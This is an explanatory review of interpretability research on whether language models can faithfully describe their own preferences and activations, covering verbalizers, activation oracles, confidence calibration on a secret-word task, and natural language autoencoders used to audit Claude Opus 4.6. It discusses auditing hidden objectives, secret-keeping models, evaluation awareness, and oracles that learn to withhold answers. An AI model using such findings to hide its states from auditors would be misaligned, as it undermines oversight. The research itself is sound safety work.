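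To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter, a small set of added weights that stored everything learned in training, layer by layer. Both choices and descriptions relied on layers five or six positions earlier at the faithful checkpoint than at the unfaithful one. Perhaps preferences must be available early enough for later layers to put them into words. A test on Qwen3-14B supports this. Training an adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the model's 40 layers produced much more faithful descriptions than training on all of them, and training on only later layers never produced comparably faithful ones.

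Atkinson and colleagues then tried to isolate what drove the choices and what drove the descriptions. They trained small adapters for new characters on top of each checkpoint and kept 32 matched pairs in which both adapters made good choices but only the one built on the later checkpoint gave faithful descriptions. They switched on each adapter's contribution in small steps to estimate how much each component affected the output, first for choices and then for descriptions. To measure how far the two tasks relied on the same components, they computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

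These scores only approximate causal effects, so Atkinson and colleagues also kept the components that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and tested the adapter on the other task. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of the full effect. This is good evidence that choices and descriptions shared more of their causes in the faithful group.

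This result is weaker evidence that sharing makes descriptions faithful. Every faithful adapter was built on the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the earlier, so other differences between the checkpoints could affect both similarity and faithfulness. Within the earlier checkpoint, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness across 100 characters was only 0.20 (interval 0.01 to 0.38). The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't reliably classify a single model.

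### What a shared cause would establish

Suppose one component stores how much Samsa dislikes noise, and both the choice of washing machine and the stated weight depend on it. Retraining that component should then change both the choice and the stated weight, because the description isn't just a script the model learned separately. This shared dependence would be useful where nobody can check a description directly. It also rules out what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", a model that describes its behaviour accurately through an unrelated mechanism. Such a model might keep giving the same description after its behaviour changed.

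The description could be inaccurate even if it shares a cause with the choice, because the model could misread the component when describing it. A shared cause also doesn't show that the model observed its own decision. The component could affect the choice and the description separately, and the description would then miss anything that affected only the choice, such as a habit of picking the first option. In this experiment, the model might also have learned that Samsa dislikes noise and used this like any other fact about a character. Lindsey prefers to call knowledge of one's own tendencies self-modelling, and reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states.

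The intervention lowered Qwen2.5-7B's confidence, but the model's answer was still that nothing had changed. A reader can therefore learn little from a causal link alone. A causally faithful description must also have the right content, so changing one part of the state should change the matching part of the description.

In Samsa's case, an experimenter could alter the shared component to change his weight for noise from −100 to +50. The model should then start choosing noisier machines and report a positive weight for noise, while its choices and reports about price stay the same. Atkinson and colleagues switched whole components on and off and measured how much of the adapter's overall effect returned, so they haven't yet shown that choices and reports change together for individual preferences.

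## A second model describes activations: whose knowledge is in the description?

Ferrara's probes detected changes that the models failed to report, but a probe reads only one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance. A verbalizer, a second language model that describes the target's activations in text, can answer many questions about them, but it also has knowledge of its own. If it receives activations from a sentence about paella and writes "Spain", the answer may come from the target's activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge of paella.

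### Putting an activation into another prompt

The simplest verbalizers need no extra training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, run the target on a text and save the activation at one layer and one token position. They then run the verbalizer, often a copy of the same model, on a new prompt such as "The largest city in x". When the computation reaches a chosen layer, they replace the activation at x with the saved one:

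verbalizer's activation at x, layer k ← f(target's activation at position i, layer ℓ)

If the two models are the same, f can leave the vector unchanged. Otherwise, f is a fitted map from one model's activations to the other's. The verbalizer then continues the prompt. If the saved activation came from the end of "United States" and the continuation includes "New York City", the method has decoded the answer.

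The verbalizer can learn about the original text only through the saved vector. But as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the verbalizer's later layers can add information that the vector didn't contain. In one example, they took activations from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" at successive layers. Activations from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", those from the fifth produced a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and those from the sixth produced a description of Diana with the years of her birth and death. This sequence is good evidence that the target gradually combines the words into one name, but not that its sixth layer contains the dates, because a verbalizer that received only the name could have supplied them.

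Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a similar method with a prompt that asks the model to summarise a message. They put the activation where the message should be. They also measure how much each word of the description depends on it:

relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". "Everest" might have a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.01 without it, for a relevancy of 0.69. "Attraction" might have 0.80 and 0.78, for a relevancy of 0.02, because the words before it already make it likely. A low score identifies words that the verbalizer would have written anyway, but a high score for "Everest" doesn't show that the activation contains more than the name in the input.

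Without training, the results also depend heavily on the prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes inserting averaged activations from scientific documents into two prompts. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt began "The following is a scientific abstract", its continuation contained some information about the topic. Even then, 100 of 500 descriptions collapsed into repetition.

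### Training a verbalizer with questions and answers

Ordinary language models are not trained to read another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents LatentQA tuning as a way to address this. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tune a verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers train models to answer questions about images.

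For each training example, another language model writes an instruction for the target, such as to talk like a pirate. It also writes a question about the resulting behaviour, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the answer. The researchers run the target on a conversation containing the instruction and record the activations of many tokens at one layer. They insert these activations into the verbalizer along with the question and train it to produce the answer. Some examples include only activations from the user's message, or from the message and the reply, so that the verbalizer can't read the instruction from the activations of the instruction's tokens.

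### The same questions without the activations

Li and colleagues tested both approaches on six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations. For example, a text might mention paella, and the question would be which country it comes from. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, each serving as both target and verbalizer. For LatentQA tuning, they inserted the activations of all tokens into the verbalizer's first layer. For Patchscopes, they inserted only the last token's activation. The text-only baseline was the same model without extra training. They counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared in the first 20 tokens.

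| Llama 3: share correct | LatentQA tuning | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

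Ministral's averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68 in the same order. Patchscopes did worst even though it had many more chances. Li and colleagues inserted each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn, 32 in Llama 3, and counted the question as correct if any continuation contained the answer. The Patchscopes score was also unstable. Llama's average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still below the baseline, when they ran the evaluation one item at a time instead of in parallel.

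The questions about athletes are an exception to the overall result, because on these LatentQA tuning clearly beat the text-only baseline in Llama 3. The target's activations may have helped, perhaps because the target had already recalled something about the athlete. The tuning could also have helped by teaching short answers, since an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it names the sport. But that explanation doesn't fit the paper's finding that a model tuned on the same questions and answers, with text in place of activations, got only 39% of the sports right when it read nearly perfect copies of the inputs.

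Even so, this kind of test is poorly suited to finding privileged information. In the original Patchscopes experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that the target could state when prompted, so none were privileged under Li and colleagues' definition. The experiment instead tested whether a vector removed from its context still supports the right answer. Patchscopes used no training data and beat a trained probe on six of 12 tasks.

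### Recovering the input text

The text-only baseline shows that the questions can be answered without activations, but it doesn't show how the verbalizers answer them. A verbalizer might in effect recover the input text from the activations and then answer from that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this possibility, known as text inversion, the "usual objection" to methods that describe activations in words.

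To test whether the activations contain enough of the text, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reproduce a passage from its layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million passages. They measured success with BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences from 0 to 100. The recovered text was almost identical to the original when the models used the activations of all tokens, with a BLEU of 95, but the best score was 13 when they used only the last token's activation. The models usually preserved the structure but often got the names wrong. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

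They then gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama 3 and asked it the same six sets of questions. It averaged 0.64 with text recovered from all tokens, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA tuning on activations from the same layer. It averaged 0.31 with text recovered from one token. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with the many attempts it usually gets, but only about 0.10 when restricted to one activation and one insertion layer. Li and colleagues write that answering from recovered text always did better in such matched comparisons, but LatentQA tuning did better on both sets of athlete questions.

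The result for all tokens adds little to the text-only baseline, since the recovered text was nearly identical to the input. The result for one token is more informative, because a rough and partly wrong reconstruction was still enough to answer almost a third of the questions. A correct answer on these questions therefore can't rule out that a verbalizer reconstructs the input text and answers from that, though neither result shows that verbalizers actually do this.

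Some researchers train verbalizers to recover the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) scores descriptions partly by how many of the source text's names and numbers they contain, and by how well they support answers to questions about that text. This sensibly penalises invented details, but it measures faithfulness to the target model's input, and a verbalizer could get a perfect score through text inversion alone.

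### Giving the two models different facts

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues taught the target facts that the verbalizer had never seen. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. For each person, language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews, on which the researchers fine-tuned the target. There were three versions of the facts:

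- In the original version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the researchers redistributed the facts, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, both names and facts are made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The target then processed "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer received the target's activations and a prompt such as "The country of origin for x".

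With the original facts, LatentQA tuning on Llama 3 named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. On its own, this would look like evidence of information from inside the target. But when the target had learned the shuffled facts, accuracy fell to 3%. Li and colleagues scored these answers again, this time against the original facts, which this target had never learned:

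| LatentQA tuning, target trained on shuffled facts | Matches what the target learned | Matches the original facts |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The verbalizer apparently recovered the name from the activations and used it to guess the rest. The 94% is higher than the 72% it reached when the target had learned the original countries. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but one would expect the opposite if the verbalizer were reading the target's knowledge.

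Patchscopes seemed to do better on some of the shuffled facts. It named the learned sport 24% of the time and the learned board game 27% of the time, compared with 3% and 0% for the text-only baseline. Here the number of attempts matters. If a single guess has a probability q of being right, the chance that at least one of 32 independent guesses is right is

1 − (1 − q)³²

A 1% chance of being right per guess gives a 28% chance of being right at least once in 32 independent guesses. The continuations in Patchscopes aren't independent, so Li and colleagues tested the effect directly by letting a model without activations answer 32 times. It reached 19% for both sport and board game, so most of the apparent advantage came from having more attempts.

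On the fantasy facts, both methods scored zero for every attribute. The target recalled 50% to 92% of these facts, depending on the attribute, when given prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". But the activations came from a different prompt, "My name is Gravos Brixuna". The target may not have recalled the country at that point, in which case a verbalizer couldn't have read it from the activations.

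In a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible values per attribute, a probe on the last token's activation was right for 18% to 38% of the people left out of its training. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time if there were ten equally common values. The activations seem to have contained some information about the facts, but possibly not much, so the zero scores are weaker evidence that verbalizers fail to read what activations contain. The answers about Aziz are still a failure, because the verbalizer gave a specific country that the target had not learned.

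Li and colleagues also taught the verbalizer about some of the people in the larger set. For people only the target had learned about, LatentQA tuning then averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. When they instead used a target that had learned none of the facts and tested people the verbalizer had learned about, the averages were 0.27 and 0.37. They conclude that the verbalizer's answers came from its own knowledge, because a faithful description of that target should score zero. Guessing could also explain much of both results, since a verbalizer that has learned ten possible sports will sometimes name the right one by chance, especially in 32 attempts.

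The verbalizer's answers can also come from the prompt. When Li and colleagues added a false suggestion to a question about a New Zealand coin, the LatentQA-tuned verbalizer generated the answer that the currency "is indeed the Shekel". With a more tentative suggestion of the forint, its answer was the New Zealand dollar. Even harmless rewording of the questions lowered its accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average, and by far more on some tasks.

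A verbalizer from another model family might make it easier to tell whose knowledge appears in a description. Li and colleagues tried this by training Ministral to read Llama 3's activations. It described texts like those in its training fairly well, but scored only 0% to 20% on the six sets of factual questions, in one case giving Japan as the origin of paella. Insufficient training may explain the low scores, as they acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't establish whose knowledge the descriptions contain.

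### What a test of decoded reports needs

A text-only baseline should get as many attempts and as much room to answer as the verbalizer. Even if the verbalizer does better, its description may contain no information from the target model beyond what was in the input, as the result for countries (72% against 36%) shows.

A no-activation baseline measures what the verbalizer would write without the activations being studied. The experimenter can leave the placeholder unfilled, as Chen and colleagues do for their relevancy score, or insert activations from an unrelated case. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a check of the second kind, using models that each had a different secret word. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models whose secret word was something else. Correctly naming "book" is therefore weak evidence,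 much weaker than correctly naming a word that descriptions rarely mention.

The test also needs facts that only the target holds. Facts that contradict the verbalizer's expectations are especially useful, because they can make the source of a wrong answer clear. The answer "Pakistan" suggests that the verbalizer relied on the name, while a zero on the fantasy facts could have several causes. Li and colleagues also suggest using facts from after the verbalizer's training data ends, or questions that the two models answer differently. On those questions, the verbalizer's answer should change to the target's when it receives the target's activations.

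A more direct test keeps the text fixed and changes the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes running the same text through three fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a different secret word. The verbalizer gave three different answers, which text inversion can't explain because the text was identical. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation Oracles* that verbalizers with broader training can recover facts that the target learned in fine-tuning and that don't appear in the input. The failures Li and colleagues found with eight-billion-parameter models therefore don't reflect a general limit on verbalizers.

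If a verbalizer fails such a test, a probe on the same activations can help establish whether they contained the fact. If the verbalizer succeeds, its description contains knowledge from the target, but that knowledge isn't necessarily privileged. The target in the fantasy experiment would have named Veloria if asked where Gravos Brixuna came from. To show that the knowledge is privileged, the experimenter also has to check whether prompting the target reveals it.

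### Useful without being privileged

A description can help an investigator even if it contains no privileged information. It might show which part of a long text an activation represents, or at which layer the words "Princess of Wales" start to refer to Diana. It might also suggest a hypothesis to test by other means, such as steering or further prompts. Li and colleagues accept that verbalizers may provide insights and call them "potentially promising".

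If we accept this defence, a plausible description is no longer evidence of what the target knows. The evidence has to come from the follow-up test, and the verbalizer has to save enough work to justify using it instead of reading the input or questioning the target. Its suggestions may also be least helpful when the target has learned something unexpected, which is when an investigator most needs them. For the target trained on shuffled facts, the verbalizer would probably give Pakistan as Mohammad Aziz's country, which an investigator might have guessed from his name. The investigator would then have no reason to suspect that the target had learned that he comes from France.

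## How confident an activation oracle should be: the secret-word experiment

If a verbalizer gave a reliable confidence estimate with its answer "Pakistan", an investigator could judge how cautiously to treat it. Activation oracles, the broadly trained verbalizers of Karvonen and colleagues, don't provide one. Their developers did not train them to express uncertainty, and acknowledge that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. Torrielli and colleagues therefore compared five ways of obtaining a confidence estimate from an oracle, using a task in which every answer is clearly right or wrong.

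### Training an oracle

An oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Karvonen and colleagues add an adapter and train it on about a million examples of three kinds:

- About 600,000 ask for the words just before or after the place where an activation came from.
- About 336,000 ask a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive.
- The remaining 64,000 are LatentQA's questions about the instructions given to the target.

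Any text can supply examples of the first kind, so they need no labels. The activations come from 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the target's layers, and from one token or several. Two thirds of the yes-or-no examples use a single token, because an oracle with activations from the whole text could answer many of the questions by recovering the text. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model takes about ten hours on one GPU.

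More varied training data seems to help. The oracle trained on all three kinds did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Li and colleagues used shuffled facts to separate a target's knowledge from a verbalizer's. On a version of those facts, oracles for three open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without training. The oracles recovered some of what the targets had learned but missed most of it.

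The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each target activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder:

new rₖ = rₖ + s × |rₖ| × (hₖ ÷ |hₖ|)

Here hₖ is the target's activation, rₖ is the oracle's, and s is the strength, normally 1. Dividing hₖ by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by |rₖ| brings it to the oracle's scale. With s = 1, if hₖ has length 200 and rₖ has length 50, the added vector has length 50. Doubling the length of hₖ would not change the oracle's input, so any information in that length is lost.

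LatentQA's method replaces rₖ instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000 times longer during training, so they switched to addition.

### A word the target never writes

For the secret-word task, researchers make 20 copies of a target model and train each to give hints about a different word, such as "moon", without writing it. They send a copy a message like "Hint me", record its activations, and ask the oracle for the secret word. The messages are the same for all 20 copies, so an oracle given only the text could be right at most one time in 20 on average, and any higher accuracy must come from the activations.

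In the original test, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Gemma 2 9B named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. An oracle that is wrong this often needs a confidence score for each answer, and its mix of right and wrong answers makes it possible to test whether those scores are accurate.

Torrielli and colleagues used the released oracles for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, a community-trained oracle for Gemma 3 27B, and one they trained themselves for Qwen3.6-27B. They combined 20 secret words with 100 messages to the target and three questions to the oracle, which gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Each sample used activations from the last ten tokens of the message.

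For three of the oracles, the activations came from the layer that gave the highest accuracy, and identifying that layer requires knowing the secrets. In Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle could read the word only from about layers 37 to 58 of 64. An investigator who didn't know the secret might choose the wrong layer and find nothing.

### Five sources of confidence

The five methods differ in how they obtain an answer or how they attach a number to it:

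- Answer probability multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer word, after the oracle has written its most likely reply.
- Agreement samples 20 replies, takes the most common answer, and uses its share as the confidence.
- The written number is the oracle's reply when asked, after its answer, how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Fixed labels replace that scale with five options from "very low" to "very high". The confidence is the probability the oracle assigns to "very high", whichever label it would write.
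- Forced choice computes the probability of each of the 20 secret words as the answer, and divides by the total:

confidence in a word = P(word) ÷ Σ P(candidate)

The candidate with the highest confidence becomes the answer. Each table cell gives AUROC first and ECE second. Agreement is measured at temperature 1.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
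| Answer probability | 0.84 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.13 | 0.67 / 0.04 | 0.91 / 0.15 |
| Agreement | 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.89 / 0.13 |
| Written number | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Fixed labels | 0.81 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 0.07 | 0.64 / 0.18 | 0.81 / 0.09 |
| Forced choice | 0.94 / 0.08 | 0.94 / 0.08 | 0.92 / 0.09 | 0.96 / 0.13 |

The written confidence number is useless for all four oracles. The Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time, which accounts for its ECE of 0.78 and its AUROC of 0.50. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to write higher numbers for its wrong answers. In two samples where the secret word was "blue", it wrote 100% after both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

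### Competition between wordings

Forced choice had the highest AUROC on every oracle. Compared with the oracle's most likely free-text reply, it also raised accuracy from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B, from 23% to 53% on Qwen3.6-27B, from 22% to 59% on Gemma 2 9B, and from 43% to 55% on Gemma 3 27B. On every oracle, at least 90% of the more confident half of forced-choice answers were correct.

Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to competition between possible replies, whose probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the candidates are "moon", "snow" and "gold", and an oracle gives them 15%, 5% and 5%. It gives "secret" 30% and "password" 20%, and spreads the rest over other words that aren't candidates. In free text, its most likely reply is "secret". In forced choice, it answers "moon" with 60% confidence, because "moon" has 15 of the candidates' 25 percentage points.

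The errors fit this explanation. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text replies contained none of the 20 candidates, and many repeated a word from the prompt, such as "secret" or "password". On these samples, forced choice found the right word 32% to 48% of the time. Even where none of the 20 sampled replies contained the right word, forced choice found it 23% to 30% of the time. Picking a candidate at random would succeed 5% of the time, so the list alone can't explain the gain, and the oracle's probabilities contained information missing from its replies.

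Training can also teach an oracle to withhold an answer. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that oracles trained on the activations of secret-keeping models could find the secret word but did not reveal it.

Forced choice always picks a candidate from the list, and its confidences always add up to 100%. If the secret were "lantern" and the list didn't include it, the method would still pick another word, perhaps with high confidence. This experiment couldn't expose that weakness because all 6,000 samples came from models with a secret on the list. An auditor would also need to know what confidence the method reports for a model with no secret.

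### How temperature changes agreement

Agreement estimates how likely the oracle is to repeat its most common answer. This is a calibrated confidence only if it matches how often that answer is right, and the experimenter can change it without changing the oracle. For answers of one token, sampling at temperature T replaces each probability p with

p^(1/T) ÷ Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the first has 78%, and at temperature 2 it has 47%. The same answer from the same activations would get a confidence of about 78%, 60% or 47%, depending on the setting.

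On Gemma 2 9B, agreement had an ECE of 0.61 at temperature 0.3, 0.18 at 1 and 0.04 at 1.75, while accuracy stayed between 20% and 22%. On Qwen3-8B, the best temperature was 1. Torrielli and colleagues therefore propose using a few secret words the investigator already knows to find the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy on those words. They recommend five words, but the benefit can be small. On Gemma 3 27B, using five words lowered ECE on the remaining words from 0.135 to 0.124.

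Choosing a temperature by ECE alone can also be a mistake. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising it from 1 to 2 improved calibration, reducing ECE from 0.15 to 0.08, but made the confidence less useful for finding correct answers, with AUROC falling from 0.85 to 0.77. Accuracy also fell, from 23% to 17%. The Brier score improved slightly, from 0.130 to 0.122, but only because the answers were more often wrong. The part of the score that depends on accuracy alone, p(1 − p), fell by more, from 0.174 to 0.142.

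### What the written number hides

Reading the probabilities of fixed labels recovered a signal from nearly the same question that had produced useless numbers. The most likely label alone would be almost as useless, because it was "very high" on nearly every sample. But the probability of "very high" varied. It might be 95% after one answer and 60% after another, even though the oracle would write the same label both times.

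Torrielli and colleagues suggest that oracles inherit a tendency to sound confident from the chat models they start as. The comparison changes both the scale and the way of reading it, since the oracle chose from 101 numbers in one case and five labels in the other. To separate these two effects, one could average the numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

The labels were well calibrated on the two 27-billion-parameter oracles, but this result is harder to rely on because the probability of writing "very high" need not match the chance of being right. On Qwen3-8B, the two were far apart. The AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.81 are better evidence that the labels contain a useful signal.

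### Choosing a method without knowing the secret

Torrielli and colleagues recommend that investigators choose a method based on what they already have. Investigators with a list of possible answers should use forced choice. Those with neither a list nor any known secrets should use agreement at temperature 1. With about five known secrets, they can tune the temperature. With more, they can rescale the answer probability, which takes one reply instead of 20.

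How well the rescaling works depends on how similar the known secrets are to the unknown one. After a logistic rescaling, answer probability on Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.02 when the fitting and test samples used the same secret words, but 0.13 when Torrielli and colleagues fitted the rescaling on ten words and tested it on the other ten. On Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0.03 and 0.10. Someone looking for a new secret is also applying the rescaling to a word it wasn't fitted on. The oracle also identifies some words much more reliably than others. At temperature 1, the Qwen3-8B oracle's most common answer was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock".

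An investigator looking for a hidden objective has no list and usually no known examples. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important one for auditing. They argue that good ranking matters more than calibration here, because the investigator can check the most confident answers first. On Gemma 2 9B, however, ranking by answer probability gives an AUROC of only 0.67, and ranking by agreement gives only 0.72.

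Even these figures may be optimistic, because the free-text methods used the list too. Torrielli and colleagues searched each reply for the 20 candidates and took the first one they found, or the reply's first word if they found none. By this rule, "The secret word is lantern" counts as "The" unless "lantern" is on the list. Without a list, an investigator needs another way to extract the answer. If the answer is a whole sentence, the investigator must also group replies by meaning to measure agreement, as semantic entropy does.

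An investigator with a specific suspicion doesn't need a list. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and comparing the scores of the two words. The researchers ask the question with the options in each order and average the results, because an oracle may favour the option it read last. Comparing only two words avoids competition from irrelevant replies, but the investigator has to think of the right possibility first.

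### Answers too vague to be wrong

Calibration also requires answers that can be right or wrong. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released Qwen3 oracles on tasks closer to safety work. They asked 77 questions about a model's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic, and another language model classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. The oracle often replied that the model was "uncertain about its calculations", which would fit almost any such problem. If all 20 samples gave this answer, agreement would be 100%, but the investigator would have learned almost nothing.

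When the answers were specific, the details were often wrong. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA". When asked to predict the results of arithmetic problems, it repeatedly gave 10 and 12, whether the correct result was 138 or −8,369. A test based on agreement could also miss repeated errors like these. Jakkli and colleagues note that the correct number might still have been high on the oracle's list of likely answers. They didn't try forced choice, which could test this.

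Another test measured whether the oracle responded to a difference in the target's state when the text was the same. It used 54 neutral phrases that the target had written both for complete problems and for problems missing a necessary fact. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems.

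Other results were more encouraging. Given four possible reasons for a change in the target's reasoning, the oracle chose correctly on 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the text at that point, a difference of only about three questions. The oracle also detected weak steering towards talking like a pirate before a reader could see it in the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the study, concludes that the problems look fixable and recommends routinely running a check without activations.

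### Better answers and a filter

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced some of the poor results to how researchers had graded the oracles. Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" regardless of the question. When asked whether a target was adjusting its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so, as with the fixed labels, the probabilities contained information missing from the written answer.

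Bauer and colleagues conclude that the near-chance results that Jakkli and colleagues got on this kind of task are largely an artefact of calibration, but that may not be the whole explanation. Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.60, which a general tendency to say "No" wouldn't lower unless they computed it from the written answers alone. They also used only 20 prompts, so the standard error is about 0.13, and part of the gap could be chance.

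Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. They had a language model split a target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but that the first part's activations might answer. This rewards an oracle for using information beyond the text. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, trained the oracle on text that the target itself had written, and doubled the injection strength. Together, these changes raised the average score on their tests, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310.

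The score for avoiding false details rose from 69% to 85%, but Bauer and colleagues say their oracles still hallucinate frequently. In one early run, a model that received the preceding text instead of activations performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence. Later oracles rank answers fairly well on some safety tasks. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.849 over five evaluations, including tests for flattery and for exploiting flaws in a reward.

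For free-text answers, Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling ten replies and keeping an answer only if at least 80% agree. On the secret-word task, accuracy was 46.6% before filtering. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were correct. Out of 100 questions, an investigator would therefore see about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, and lose about 28 correct answers. The filter is worth using if acting on a false answer would have bad consequences, but the lack of an answer is then weak evidence that the target has no secret.

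### The same question in other words

Repeated sampling measures how much an oracle's answers to one question vary, but another wording might produce a different answer just as consistently. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple wording changes shifted the oracles' evaluation scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test of whether a model was deliberately giving poor answers, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

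Only the second question suggests an explanation, so part of the shift may come from that hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that an oracle can build a false answer around the question it is asked. When they asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They trained their oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse. The 10% may therefore not apply to oracles with broader training.

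Bauer and colleagues found that AUROC was much less sensitive to wording than accuracy was. This suggests that rewording often shifts the threshold for a "Yes" without changing how the oracle ranks cases by likelihood. A single answer is then hard to interpret, because a "Yes" could reflect the activation or the wording. Asking the question in several neutral forms, with activations from unrelated cases as a control, would help separate the two.

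## A natural language autoencoder applied to Claude Opus 4.6

Unlike an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built NLAs for three of the company's models and used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the Russian case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The researchers suspected, and later found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an oracle. Asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker would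 itself have suggested the answer.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector in four or five short passages. The target's activation h, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding, the vector that normally represents a token at a model's input. The verbalizer then samples a description z at temperature 1. It receives one activation and none of the text that the target was processing.

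The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description. It keeps the target's layers up to the one that h came from and drops the rest, so it produces activations from the same depth. It reads z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ:

h → verbalizer → z → reconstructor → ĥ

Training minimizes the average squared distance |h − ĥ|². The software first scales every activation to length 1, so information in the length is lost, as it is with activation oracles.

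Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) ÷ (average of |h − mean activation|²)

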